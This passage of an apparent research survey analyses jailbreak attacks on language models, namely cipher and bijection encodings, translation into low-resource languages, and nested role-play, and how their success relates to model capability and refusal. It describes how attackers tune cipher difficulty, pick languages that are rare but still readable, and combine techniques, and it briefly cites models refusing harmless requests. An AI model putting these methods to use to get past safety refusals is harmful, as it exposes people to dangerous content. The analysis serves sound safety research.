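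This looks like a capability threshold below which models answer incoherently and above which they give harmful answers. GPT-5.5 may already be most of the way past it. But the evidence is thin. Five successes in five samples are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 50%. Rivasseau also adjusted the cipher and the amount of teaching for each model, so the rates cannot be compared directly. The paper reports no scores on harmless questions.

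Every test ran with the models' reasoning turned off. When it was on, the models first translated the request into plain English, and the cipher alone no longer got past their refusals. Developers can therefore block this version of the attack by requiring some reasoning. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, doesn't let users turn reasoning off, and Rivasseau considers it and its successors mostly unlikely to be vulnerable for now.

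Two years before Rivasseau, other researchers had taught invented ciphers to Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini by making the ciphers easier. Rivasseau's explanation for the failures, that earlier models were too weak to learn a cipher from a prompt, is therefore too simple.

### Varying the difficulty

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) measured and controlled the difficulty of the code. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from the letters of the alphabet to other letters, numbers, or tokens. A computer generates the mapping at random, and the model learns it from harmless examples in the prompt before receiving the harmful request. An attacker can make the mapping easier by leaving more letters unchanged, or harder by using longer replacements.

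One study tested codes of varying difficulty on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, using 35 requests with six tries at each. A language model sorted the failures into refusals, incoherent replies, and unhelpful ones, such as repeating the request back. When the code was easy and close to plain English, the models understood the requests and usually refused them. As the code got harder, refusals fell to zero and incoherent replies became common. The attack's success rate rose at first, peaked at a middling difficulty, and then fell to zero.

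They also gave the models harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, written in the same codes. Scores fell steadily as the codes got harder. MMLU scores also depend on knowledge, but each question requires the same knowledge in every code, so the drop is due to the codes. Of these cipher experiments, this one comes closest to measuring U separately from refusal.

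The peak follows from the earlier formula if both rates depend on the difficulty, d:

success(d) = U(d) × (1 − R(d))

As the difficulty d rises, U and R both fall. The fall in U lowers success, while the fall in R raises it. Success peaks where a small increase in d would reduce U by the same percentage as it would raise 1 − R, the share of understood requests that the model answers.

A more capable model can read harder codes, so its U starts to fall at a greater difficulty, and its peak should also shift toward harder codes. Whether the peak is also higher depends on R. If the stronger model also keeps recognizing and refusing harmful requests in harder codes, the peak shifts but doesn't get higher.

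Huang and colleagues claim that both things happen. They compared several model families and found that the attack's success peaked higher on the more capable model in a family, so they describe the attack as "stronger with scale". They suspect that decoding uses up capacity that the model needs for recognizing harm. The Gemini models did not follow the same curve. Success on them kept rising as the codes got easier, with no turning point, which would happen if they rarely refused even lightly disguised requests.

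The paper's largest test gives little support to the claim about height. It used all 320 requests in the test portion of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with the best code that the researchers had found for each model:

| Model | Attack success rate | Tries allowed per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 |
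| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 |

Attack success was lower on Opus than on Haiku and lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o-mini, the opposite of what we would expect if vulnerability rose with capability. But the differences within each family are only four to eight points, and most are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that success was roughly flat. On a smaller set of 50 requests, the success rates for the three Claude models were again close, at 92% to 94%, but the rate was 66% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-4o-mini.

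The unequal numbers of tries are a concern because Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of tries was enough to reverse the ranking of two other attacks. But correcting for them here would not make the claim hold. The Claude models had equal numbers of tries on HarmBench, and GPT-4o had more tries than GPT-4o-mini and still resisted better. Cutting GPT-4o's tries from 40 to 20 would put the attack's success rate against it between 36% and 59%, which would, if anything, widen the gap between it and the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku.

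The claim rests instead on a subset of 35 HarmBench requests, five from each of seven categories. An advantage of that comparison is that every model got six tries. But with 35 requests, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and a single request changes the rate by nearly three points. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements for each model also tends to overstate the peak. The subset is good enough to show that a peak exists, since the success rate rose from near zero to a maximum and fell back to zero, but not to rank the peaks of similar models.

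The other half of the claim, that the peak moves toward harder codes, is somewhat better supported. The codes that worked best on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were of a harder kind than the one that worked best on Haiku, but the same setting worked best on both GPT models.

Success was probably flat because the researchers could adjust the code's difficulty. They also tried eleven encodings from earlier papers, including Base64 and Morse, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. This success rate fell from 39.7% on Claude 3 Haiku to 27.8% on Opus and 20.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but rose from 15.3% on GPT-4o-mini to 28.1% on GPT-4o. A fixed encoding has only one level of difficulty, so it can stop working as models become more capable. An attacker who can adjust the difficulty can search for a level that the target can read but does not reliably refuse.

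There may not always be such a level. GPT-5 read Handa and colleagues' layered ciphers and refused nearly every request in them. But that search covered only a dozen layered combinations, and Huang and colleagues noted that the hardest codes they tried were beyond every model in 2024. A negative result on one range of difficulty is weak evidence about codes that only a later model could learn.

### What current models can decode

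Decoding benchmarks measure U more directly, because most of their texts are harmless. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei et al., 2025) tested 18 models on 2,358 problems in nine ciphers. Each model saw three texts with their encrypted versions, then had to work out the rule and decode a new text. Only exact matches counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 45.1%, followed by OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 40.6% and DeepSeek-R1 at 25.9%. The older of two GPT-4o versions scored 8.8% and the newer 6.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.4%.

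These models differed far less on ordinary benchmarks. Reasoning models generally did better than others, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, beat all of them, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored below 1%. General capability is therefore only a rough guide to U.

The type of cipher mattered as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 83% of the ROT13 texts and 2% of those in the Vigenère cipher, which changes its substitution from letter to letter according to a keyword. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, found the same unevenness without giving any examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of Caesar texts and 96% of Morse exactly, and GPT-4o 66% and 81%. Six further methods defeated both of them and four other models almost completely, with no score above 1%. (One of the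 six was AES, a modern encryption standard that nobody should be able to read without the key.)

Counting only exact matches understates how much a model has understood. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini decoded 41% of the Caesar texts exactly, but its output was on average 86% similar to the original, character by character. A text with a few wrong letters is usually still readable, which fits Handa and colleagues' finding that attacks could succeed after partial decoding.

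Base64 is harder to decode exactly than it looks because it splits the eight-bit codes of ordinary characters into six-bit pieces, so half of its symbols mix parts of two neighboring characters. Even so, *Base64Bench*, a small benchmark of encoding and decoding, reports "pretty impressive" results.

All the models tested in CipherBank date from 2024 or just after, and newer models can decode more. GPT-5 decoded 66% of Handa and colleagues' harmful requests in Base64 and 76% in one of the invented ciphers. Its ability is probably higher than these figures, since a model may refuse a harmful request without writing out the decoded text. GPT-5 decoded only 38% of requests in which the letters of each word were reversed. Reversing letters is a much simpler change than ROT13, so refusal is a more likely explanation than inability.

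Capable models still have limits with ciphers. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 failed to undo an unknown letter substitution applied to an unknown language, even with examples, word meanings and step-by-step instructions. Context would have helped little there, as with Handa and colleagues' random characters. Reasoning in a cipher is also harder than reading one. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that prompting alone could not get any of the open-weight models in its tests to reason coherently in ROT13.

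Agents can break some ciphers as well as decode messages in a prompt. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether they can produce working attacks on ciphers, with two runs at each task. On the first tier of tasks, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded on 85.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 75.5% each, Claude Opus 4.8 on 73.5%, and the open-weight GLM 5.2 on 65.3%. On a much harder second tier, Mythos 5 broke 35.7% of the ciphers in their easiest scaled-down form and 8.9% at full strength. These scores measure skill at breaking ciphers, not at following instructions in a cipher that someone has explained, but an agent that can break an unfamiliar cipher will rarely have trouble reading one whose rule it knows. Two other models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, have no scores because their safeguards blocked the evaluation.

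## Low-resource languages and nested role-play

Two other families of jailbreak seem to need a capable target. One translates the harmful request into a language that is rare online, and the other puts it in a story told by a character inside another story. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2024), a survey of 129 papers, traces many kinds of attack, including role-play and multilingual ones, to abilities that models gain in training. But an attack can draw on an ability without being comprehension-gated, as many-shot jailbreaking shows.

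Researchers call a language low-resource if there is little text in it to train on. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the cutoff at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that most developers use for pretraining. English made up 43% of a 2024 version of the collection, Tamil 0.047% and Welsh 0.012%, according to *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025). Bengali is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff even though it has about 285 million native speakers.

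### Rare languages and GPT-4

The best-known result comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They put 520 harmful instructions through Google Translate into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. People then sorted the replies into the same three groups that Wei and colleagues had used. Here are the results for English and five of the twelve languages:

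| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered ÷ (answered + refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

If the unclear replies are the ones where GPT-4 did not understand the request, the last column estimates 1 − R, the share of understood requests that it answered. On that assumption, GPT-4 understood about 70% of the Zulu requests and about 33% of the Hmong ones. The attack therefore worked almost twice as often in Zulu, even though GPT-4 refused a smaller share of the Hmong requests it understood. If GPT-4 had understood every Hmong request and still refused the same share, the attack would have succeeded 86% of the time.

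A rarer language weakens refusal, because safety training contains few or no examples in it, but it also weakens the answer, because pretraining contained few examples too. We therefore expect attacks to work best in languages that are rare but not too rare, much as the invented letter codes worked best at a moderate difficulty. Rarity isn't the only factor, though, because GPT-4 had about as much trouble understanding Guarani as Hmong but refused over half of the Guarani requests it did understand.

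These estimates of U are rough. Some unclear replies were nonsense, and in others GPT-4 misread a word, such as taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. But GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English, which required reading at least some of it. Google Translate may also have garbled some requests before they reached GPT-4. Yong and colleagues did not investigate how often each of these happened.

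The success rates probably overstate harm. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality, and Souly and colleagues failed to reproduce the paper's Scots Gaelic result. The headline figure of 79% also counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four rarest languages. Four independent tries at the individual rates would produce at least one success about 84% of the time, so combining the languages adds nothing beyond the extra tries.

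Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two effects separately. They had GPT-4 sort its own translated replies to harmful requests into harmful, harmless (a refusal) and irrelevant, and calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all

These are very close to 1 − R and U, except that the following rate comes from harmful requests rather than harmless ones. In nine high-resource languages, such as Spanish and Turkish, GPT-4's following rate was 98% to 100% and its harmful rate was at most 2%. In nine low-resource languages, such as Hausa, Igbo and Maori, the following rate averaged 74% and the harmful rate averaged 30%. (The paper's text gives 80% and 35%, which don't match its table.) Multiplying the two rates for each language gives an average success rate of about 22%.

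Both effects therefore occur in GPT-4. But neither experiment tested a weaker model on the same requests, so they cannot show that GPT-4's ability made it more vulnerable than its predecessors.

### Weaker models in the same languages

Deng and colleagues did test weaker models. Their test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful requests in English, which native speakers translated into nine other languages, so garbled translation is less of a worry. GPT-4 labeled each reply as unsafe, safe or invalid, where invalid means irrelevant or incoherent. The table gives averages for the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), with no other jailbreak added:

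| Model | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid | Unsafe ÷ (unsafe + safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 28.8% | 9.4% | 61.8% | 75% |
| SeaLLM-v2 7B | 20.9% | 33.9% | 45.3% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.7% | 65.2% | 33.1% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | 78.4% | 6.7% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 83.5% | 6.4% | 11% |

Vicuna is the clearest case of a model that failed to understand the requests. It had no specific safety training and gave unsafe replies to 57% of the requests in English. Translating them into low-resource languages halved that rate, and Vicuna mostly produced irrelevant or broken text instead. Its safe replies also fell, from 38% to 9%, so more refusals can't explain the drop in unsafe ones.

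SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, was trained on Javanese, and 12% of its replies in that language were invalid and 6% unsafe. In Bengali and Swahili, which its developers had not focused on, about 60% were invalid and 26% to 30% unsafe. The training evidently improved both understanding and refusal.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is evidence against a capability gate. The two models differed greatly on Base64, but here they had almost the same share of invalid replies, so both could apparently read the requests. GPT-4 was safer in seven of the nine languages, all but Chinese and Javanese. The difference was therefore mostly in R, which was higher for GPT-4.

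In a further experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been given instructions it couldn't follow. When the researchers added a long English role-play jailbreak to the translated requests, 81% of the model's replies in the nine languages were unsafe. The rate fell to 59% when they translated the jailbreak too, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They suspected that the model no longer fully understood the instructions. That is plausible, since in Bengali a short question is much easier to follow than a long list of rules, but they didn't test the model on harmless instructions of the same length.

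Understanding a language also matters for learning to refuse in it. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on translated examples of preferred answers. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 77% to 66% in high-resource languages, but only from 80% to 78% in low-resource ones, and they concluded that the bottleneck lies in pretraining. A similar approach worked better on a stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 500 examples in ten languages, and its rate of unsafe replies outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, with some loss of general ability.

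Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B shows how changes in the two rates can offset each other. According to Shen and colleagues, chat training cut the harmful rate in high-resource languages from 77% to 36% but raised the following rate from 33% to 91%. Multiplying the average rates gives a rise in harmful replies from roughly 26% of the total to 32%. The chat model refused much more often but still gave slightly more harmful replies, because it had also learned to follow requests more reliably. These levels deserve some suspicion, however. On MultiJail, the same chat model gave unsafe replies to only 2% of requests in high-resource languages, so the choice of requests or judge must matter a great deal.

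### Stronger models that resisted translation

In two other comparisons, the stronger models resisted jailbreaks better. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four versions of Vicuna on 365 questions in nine languages. GPT-4 was generally the best defended. On questions about fraud, for example, the attack success rate was 70% for the older 7B Vicuna, 11% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for GPT-4.

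Without any added role-play, GPT-4 was not much better than GPT-3.5 overall at refusing the test questions, partly because the test included questions that models of the time usually answered anyway. For example, GPT-3.5 answered questions about adult content 77% of the time and GPT-4 answered them 76% of the time. One of these questions asked how to advertise escort services.

This is weaker evidence against gating than it looks. The researchers included few rare languages, to keep the translations accurate, and even GPT-3.5 reads eight of their nine well, such as French, Arabic and Japanese. The ninth was Swahili, the only one in which GPT-4 had a relatively high attack success rate. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found a similar pattern. All four models it tested were less safe outside English, and ChatGPT was the safest of them.

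Broomfield and colleagues provide a harder case for the idea that better readers are more vulnerable. They translated harmful requests into Welsh and Tamil and measured both the attack's success and how often each model understood:

| Model | Welsh: understood | Welsh: success | Tamil: understood | Tamil: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 18% | 33% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
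| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 6% | 22% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 2% | 38% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The two Gemini models understood the most and never gave a harmful answer. Across the six models, attacks tended to succeed less often when understanding was better. We would expect this if R rose along with U, whereas a gate alone would produce the opposite pattern.

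But the understanding rates come from harmful requests and count on-topic refusals as understanding, so they overstate how much models that refuse a lot understand. The margins of error suggest that the success tests used about 50 requests per language, so the attack's true success rate on Gemini could be as high as 6%. The two judges' results also sometimes conflict. When the Welsh text was inside an image, GPT-4o was judged to understand 4% of the requests, yet the attack was judged to succeed on 86%. Any score above zero in any of three runs counted as a success, which may explain part of the gap, but it's hard to believe that both figures are right.

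The same group also disguised English requests by word substitution and asked for replies in Welsh. Capability did not predict success well. The attack worked on 48% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 58% to GPT-4, but on 84% to Claude 3 Sonnet and only 11% to the more capable Claude 3 Opus.

### Multilingual results from 2025 and 2026

Translation alone no longer makes the leading models much more likely to reply unsafely. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 replies. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the unsafe rates in low- and high-resource languages were within one percentage point of each other. For GPT-4 in 2023, the gap was between six and seven points.

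MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its requests. Its rarest languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, are also less rare than languages like Hmong or Guarani, and even in 2023 GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to only about 10% of requests in them. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) covers isiZulu and isiXhosa, along with Afrikaans and Kiswahili, and also found that simple translation no longer worked well on models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

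Spreading the request over a conversation still worked on those models, drawing harmful replies 60% to 78% of the time in Afrikaans, depending on the model, and 22% to 58% in isiZulu. Much of the difference came from bad machine translation, rather than from better safety in isiZulu or a failure to understand it. With human translators, the success rate rose by 31% in isiZulu and 29% in isiXhosa. The models could read the languages better than the automated test suggested, so tests that rely on machine translation may underestimate U.

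Smaller open models still have the gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English but 35 to 375 in five other languages, or 9.3%. That is close to what GPT-4 did in low-resource languages three years earlier. The paper left out a third group of requests, about copyright, because the results turned out to depend on what the model was able to do in each language rather than on its safety. It's the same confusion of U with R, caught in time. (No Yoruba speaker checked the labels for Yoruba, which had the highest rate in one category.)

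Among current models, the vulnerable ones seem to be those that read a language fairly well but have had little safety training in it. GPT-4 fit this description in 2023, while Vicuna was too weak to. Frontier models no longer fit it, at least for the languages in MultiJail, but it isn't clear how much of this is due to general capability and how much to developers adding safety data in more languages.

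*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for a cause inside models by measuring the internal signal that precedes a refusal in English. Harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of that signal in most combinations of language and model. The paper suggests that the models grasp the concepts but do not connect them to refusal, which would be low R with high U. As evidence that the models grasp the concepts, it reports that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a request had very similar internal representations. But both versions were in the same language, so a model might represent them alike without understanding either well.

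Refusing too much is also a problem. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve South Asian languages and found that some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts while others missed harmful content. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same safety verdict across languages. If that figure counts only prompts where all twelve verdicts matched, it could be this low even if each language agreed with the usual verdict about 84% of the time.

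None of these results uses harmless requests in the same languages to separate U from R. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that when a model has to write freely in a language it barely knows, its language errors are hard to tell apart from safety failures. The paper instead has the model choose between fixed answers and compares the probabilities it gives them. The model then doesn't have to write in the language, though it still has to read it.

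### Stories within stories

In the *One Thousand and One Nights*, Scheherazade tells the king stories whose characters tell stories of their own. To write nested stories like these, a model has to keep track of who is speaking, at which level and to whom. If the request also has a practical aim, such as a bread recipe that the innermost characters work out together, the model has to keep to that aim through every level and carry the result back to the outermost one. A model that loses track will write a story with no usable recipe. To refuse a harmful version of the request, a model has to recognize that instructions are just as usable when a fictional character gives them.

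Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DeepInception*, built a jailbreak on this kind of nesting and tried it on six models. GPT-4 rated how harmful each reply was. The results are average ratings rather than success rates, on a scale that seems to run from 1 to 5 and appears as a percentage, so a flat refusal would score 20%. The last column adds a defense that reminds the model to act responsibly:

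| Model | Nested role-play | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 71.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 20.8% |

The attack scored highest on two of the weakest models, which we wouldn't expect if it only worked on capable ones. At least for Vicuna, a simple explanation is that it answers most harmful requests in English anyway. Its high score also doesn't show that it followed the nested story. The judge rated only harm, so a reply that ignored the story and answered the question directly would have scored just as well.

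The effect of adding layers is a better hint. Going from one layer to five made the replies more harmful, but with too many layers models sometimes drifted from the original aim. This resembles the rise and fall that Huang and colleagues found as they made their codes harder. If the attack depends on a model's ability to follow the nesting, stronger models should be able to handle more layers before they drift. *DeepInception* illustrates this drift with example dialogues, but a count of how often it happened with each model would have been more useful.

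The reminder had almost no effect on Vicuna and didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score rose slightly, but it lowered the scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 2 to about the level of a refusal. The stronger GPT models could evidently recognize the harm inside the story once prompted to look for it. They may also have become more likely to refuse stories in general; the paper reports that another defense made models refuse ordinary requests for fiction.

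On a second set of harmful requests, the nested prompt barely worked. Five models scored between 21.6% and 22.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored less than half what it had on the first set. With automated follow-up questions, the scores rose to 31% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Llama 3 70B, 42% for GPT-4, 57% for GPT-4o and 70% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The larger Llama model scored slightly higher than the smaller one, but among the GPT models the weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored highest.

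The models in these tests may not have been weak enough. The smallest had seven billion parameters, and a model that size can probably follow a story with a few levels. The models that seemed to lose track of elaborate instructions in Wang and colleagues' tests were even smaller.

Ordinary role-play gives mixed results on larger models. When Li, Shi and colleagues added seven role-play jailbreaks to their translated questions, GPT-4's defenses weakened the least. But under most of these jailbreaks, Vicuna 1.5 lost a larger share of its safe answers at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Newer models may refuse, as GPT-5.1 presumably did with the nested attack in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

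If nested role-play requires a minimum level of capability, that threshold is low, and most models had passed it by 2023. The evidence for a threshold is weaker here than for ciphers or rare languages. A tester could easily check for one by asking for a bread recipe through as many layers of role-play as the attack uses and seeing whether the model produces a usable recipe.

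## Why understanding outruns refusal, and whether better models close the gap

GPT-4 could read Zulu and Morse code, but it refused harmful requests in them far less reliably than in English. Researchers have offered three explanations for gaps like this, with different implications for how better models will behave. Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization and competing objectives, and Huang and colleagues proposed what they call computational overload.

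### Three explanations

If mismatched generalization is the cause, a larger model trained on the same safety data should be less safe on unusual inputs, because it can understand more of them. The remedy is refusal training on a wider range of inputs, and how much is needed depends on how far each new example generalizes.

Under competing objectives, the model's training to refuse conflicts with its training to follow instructions and write plausible text. An attack exploits this by giving harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while also refusing. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximizes. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited, it was roughly:

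objective = reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward reflects human preferences, including the preference for refusing harmful requests. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier state, and β and γ set their weights. Training therefore always trades some safety against the model's earlier behavior, whatever the model's size. Wei and colleagues conclude that scaling alone won't remove this conflict. Better judgment should still help, because a model that recognizes what an instruction is for has more reason to prioritize the rule against harm.

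Under overload, decoding uses up capacity that the model needs for recognizing harm. Suppose a model has capacity C, reading and answering a coded request takes effort D, and recognizing harm takes a further effort H. The model can answer if D is no more than C, but it can answer and also recognize harm only if D + H is no more than C. It is vulnerable in between:

C − H < D ≤ C

If C is 10 and H is 2, codes with a difficulty between 8 and 10 are dangerous. Doubling C moves the range to between 18 and 20 but doesn't narrow it. Each stronger model would then be safe against the codes that broke its predecessor but vulnerable to harder ones. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative.

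### Telling the explanations apart

Huang and colleagues found that attack success rose and then fell as their codes got harder. This fits both overload and mismatched generalization. A harder code is also less like the English in the safety data, so R should fall under either explanation. Rivasseau found that models refused below a certain level of difficulty, which differed by model, and both explanations fit that result too.

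The benefit of reasoning that Rivasseau observed is just as ambiguous, because writing out the decoded request does two things. It puts the request back into plain English, where refusal training applies, and it separates decoding from recognizing harm, so the two no longer compete for the same capacity.

A better test uses an input that is easy to read but rare in safety data. Overload predicts that models will refuse almost as they normally do, while mismatched generalization predicts that they will refuse less reliably. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, came close to running this test on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, in plain text and in two altered alphabets, one made of lookalike letters and the other of symbols that resemble bold type. They also checked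 whether each model could decode the text.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Lookalike letters | Bold-style letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% | 59% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% | 86% / 9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% | 44% / 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% | 100% / 100% |

Tülu 3 decoded the bold-style letters perfectly, yet refused only 44% of the harmful requests written in them, compared with 95% in plain text. This is high U with a large drop in R. Since the letters seem to take little effort to read, mismatched generalization explains the drop more naturally than overload does. The effect depends on the model, because Qwen2.5 also read the letters perfectly but refused almost as often as before. Mistral 7B's 100% refusal rate shows only that it refused text it could not read at all.

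The lookalike letters had the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, and a benchmark with only harmful requests would have scored it as almost perfectly safe. Zhang and colleagues measure this with what they call the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

Llama's gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero. Much of that drop came from the message surrounding the requests, which announced an encoding, rather than from decoding. When the researchers kept that message but left the requests in plain text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones, apparently because the message looked like an attack. On Qwen2.5, the message alone made almost no difference, and the altered letters accounted for nearly all of the drop. Some of that drop could be due to overload, because the lookalike letters were slightly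 harder to decode than the bold-style ones.

The experiment also tested whether ordinary post-training closes the gap. Tülu 3's developers released a version after each of three training stages: fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. From the first version to the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in lookalike letters. Both improved by about the same amount, so the encoded requests were still 34 points behind at the end, compared with 35 at the beginning. If wider refusal training is the remedy, it probably has to include the unusual inputs themselves.

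Attacks can also give the model more work in plain language, with nothing to decode. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, published in April, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and the best combinations reached 71.4%. They present this as evidence for mismatched generalization, since the model may have learned to resist each technique without learning to resist them together.

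But they also attribute the result to overload, arguing that the extra tasks left the model less capacity to judge safety. The combinations were both unfamiliar and demanding, so the test can't show whether unfamiliarity or overload caused the result. A pair of techniques worked as well as all three, which counts slightly against overload, since the third gave the model more to do without making the attack succeed more often.

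The evidence is also weak. The test had 70 requests, but the success rates correspond to one and five of its seven categories of harm. With a sample of seven, two equally effective attacks would differ by this much by chance about one time in ten. Shida and colleagues tested no weaker model and didn't measure understanding on harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the attack depends on capability.

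Competing objectives are easier to isolate. One of Wei and colleagues' attacks used plain English instructions to discourage the usual ways of refusing. GPT-4 answered 25% of harmful requests with these instructions and none when the researchers reversed them. One attack can also exploit both weaknesses. Adding similar instructions to the Base64 attack raised its success rate from 34% to 56% on GPT-4 and from 38% to 66% on Claude v1.3.

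Claude v1.3 also shows how narrowly training can work. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and a role-play jailbreak that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 never worked on it. The training did not protect it from Base64 attacks, and it also led Claude to refuse a harmless question inside the role-play.

All three explanations probably describe something real. Mismatched generalization has the most direct support. Overload has the least, because no experiment has yet varied decoding effort while holding the input's familiarity constant.

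### Evidence that more capable models resist better

In the largest study of attacks in ordinary language, more capable models were usually harder to break. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack other language models in over 600 pairings. They removed the attackers' refusals, then had them use four published methods that imitate human testers, including persuasion, role-play and gradual escalation over a conversation. Each pair had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

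To measure capability, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They defined the capability gap between an attacker scoring a and a target scoring t as:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points of accuracy represent a larger difference in ability. For each target they then fitted a line:

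logit(attack success rate) = k × δ + b

The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62% should succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equally capable target, and 9% against one that scores 80%. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models also came close to the results for newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI.

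Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human testers, whose ability stays fixed, will find it steadily harder to break new models. Their forecast assumes that a human tester is equivalent to a model that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, which is a guess about how benchmark scores relate to skill at persuasion. It also assumes that nobody finds a much better method of attack.

Newer target models have usually had better safety training as well as greater capability, and the study couldn't measure the safety training separately. Its effect can be large. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability predicted, and the researchers left them out of the main fit. Three were Llama 2 models, which are known to refuse too much, and the fourth, Llama 3 8B, may have been trained against similar attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

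The study also provides little evidence about comprehension-gated attacks, because its attacks used ordinary language that nearly every target could read. Its results are therefore mostly about R. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences than in technical subjects, and the researchers suspect that psychological insight helps. This fits the idea that better judgment helps a model resist persuasion, as we would expect under competing objectives.

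A cipher attack doesn't require an attacker as capable as the target, because a short program can encode the request. Attack success fell in Panfilov and colleagues' results because the attacker was at a disadvantage, which may not apply to ciphers.

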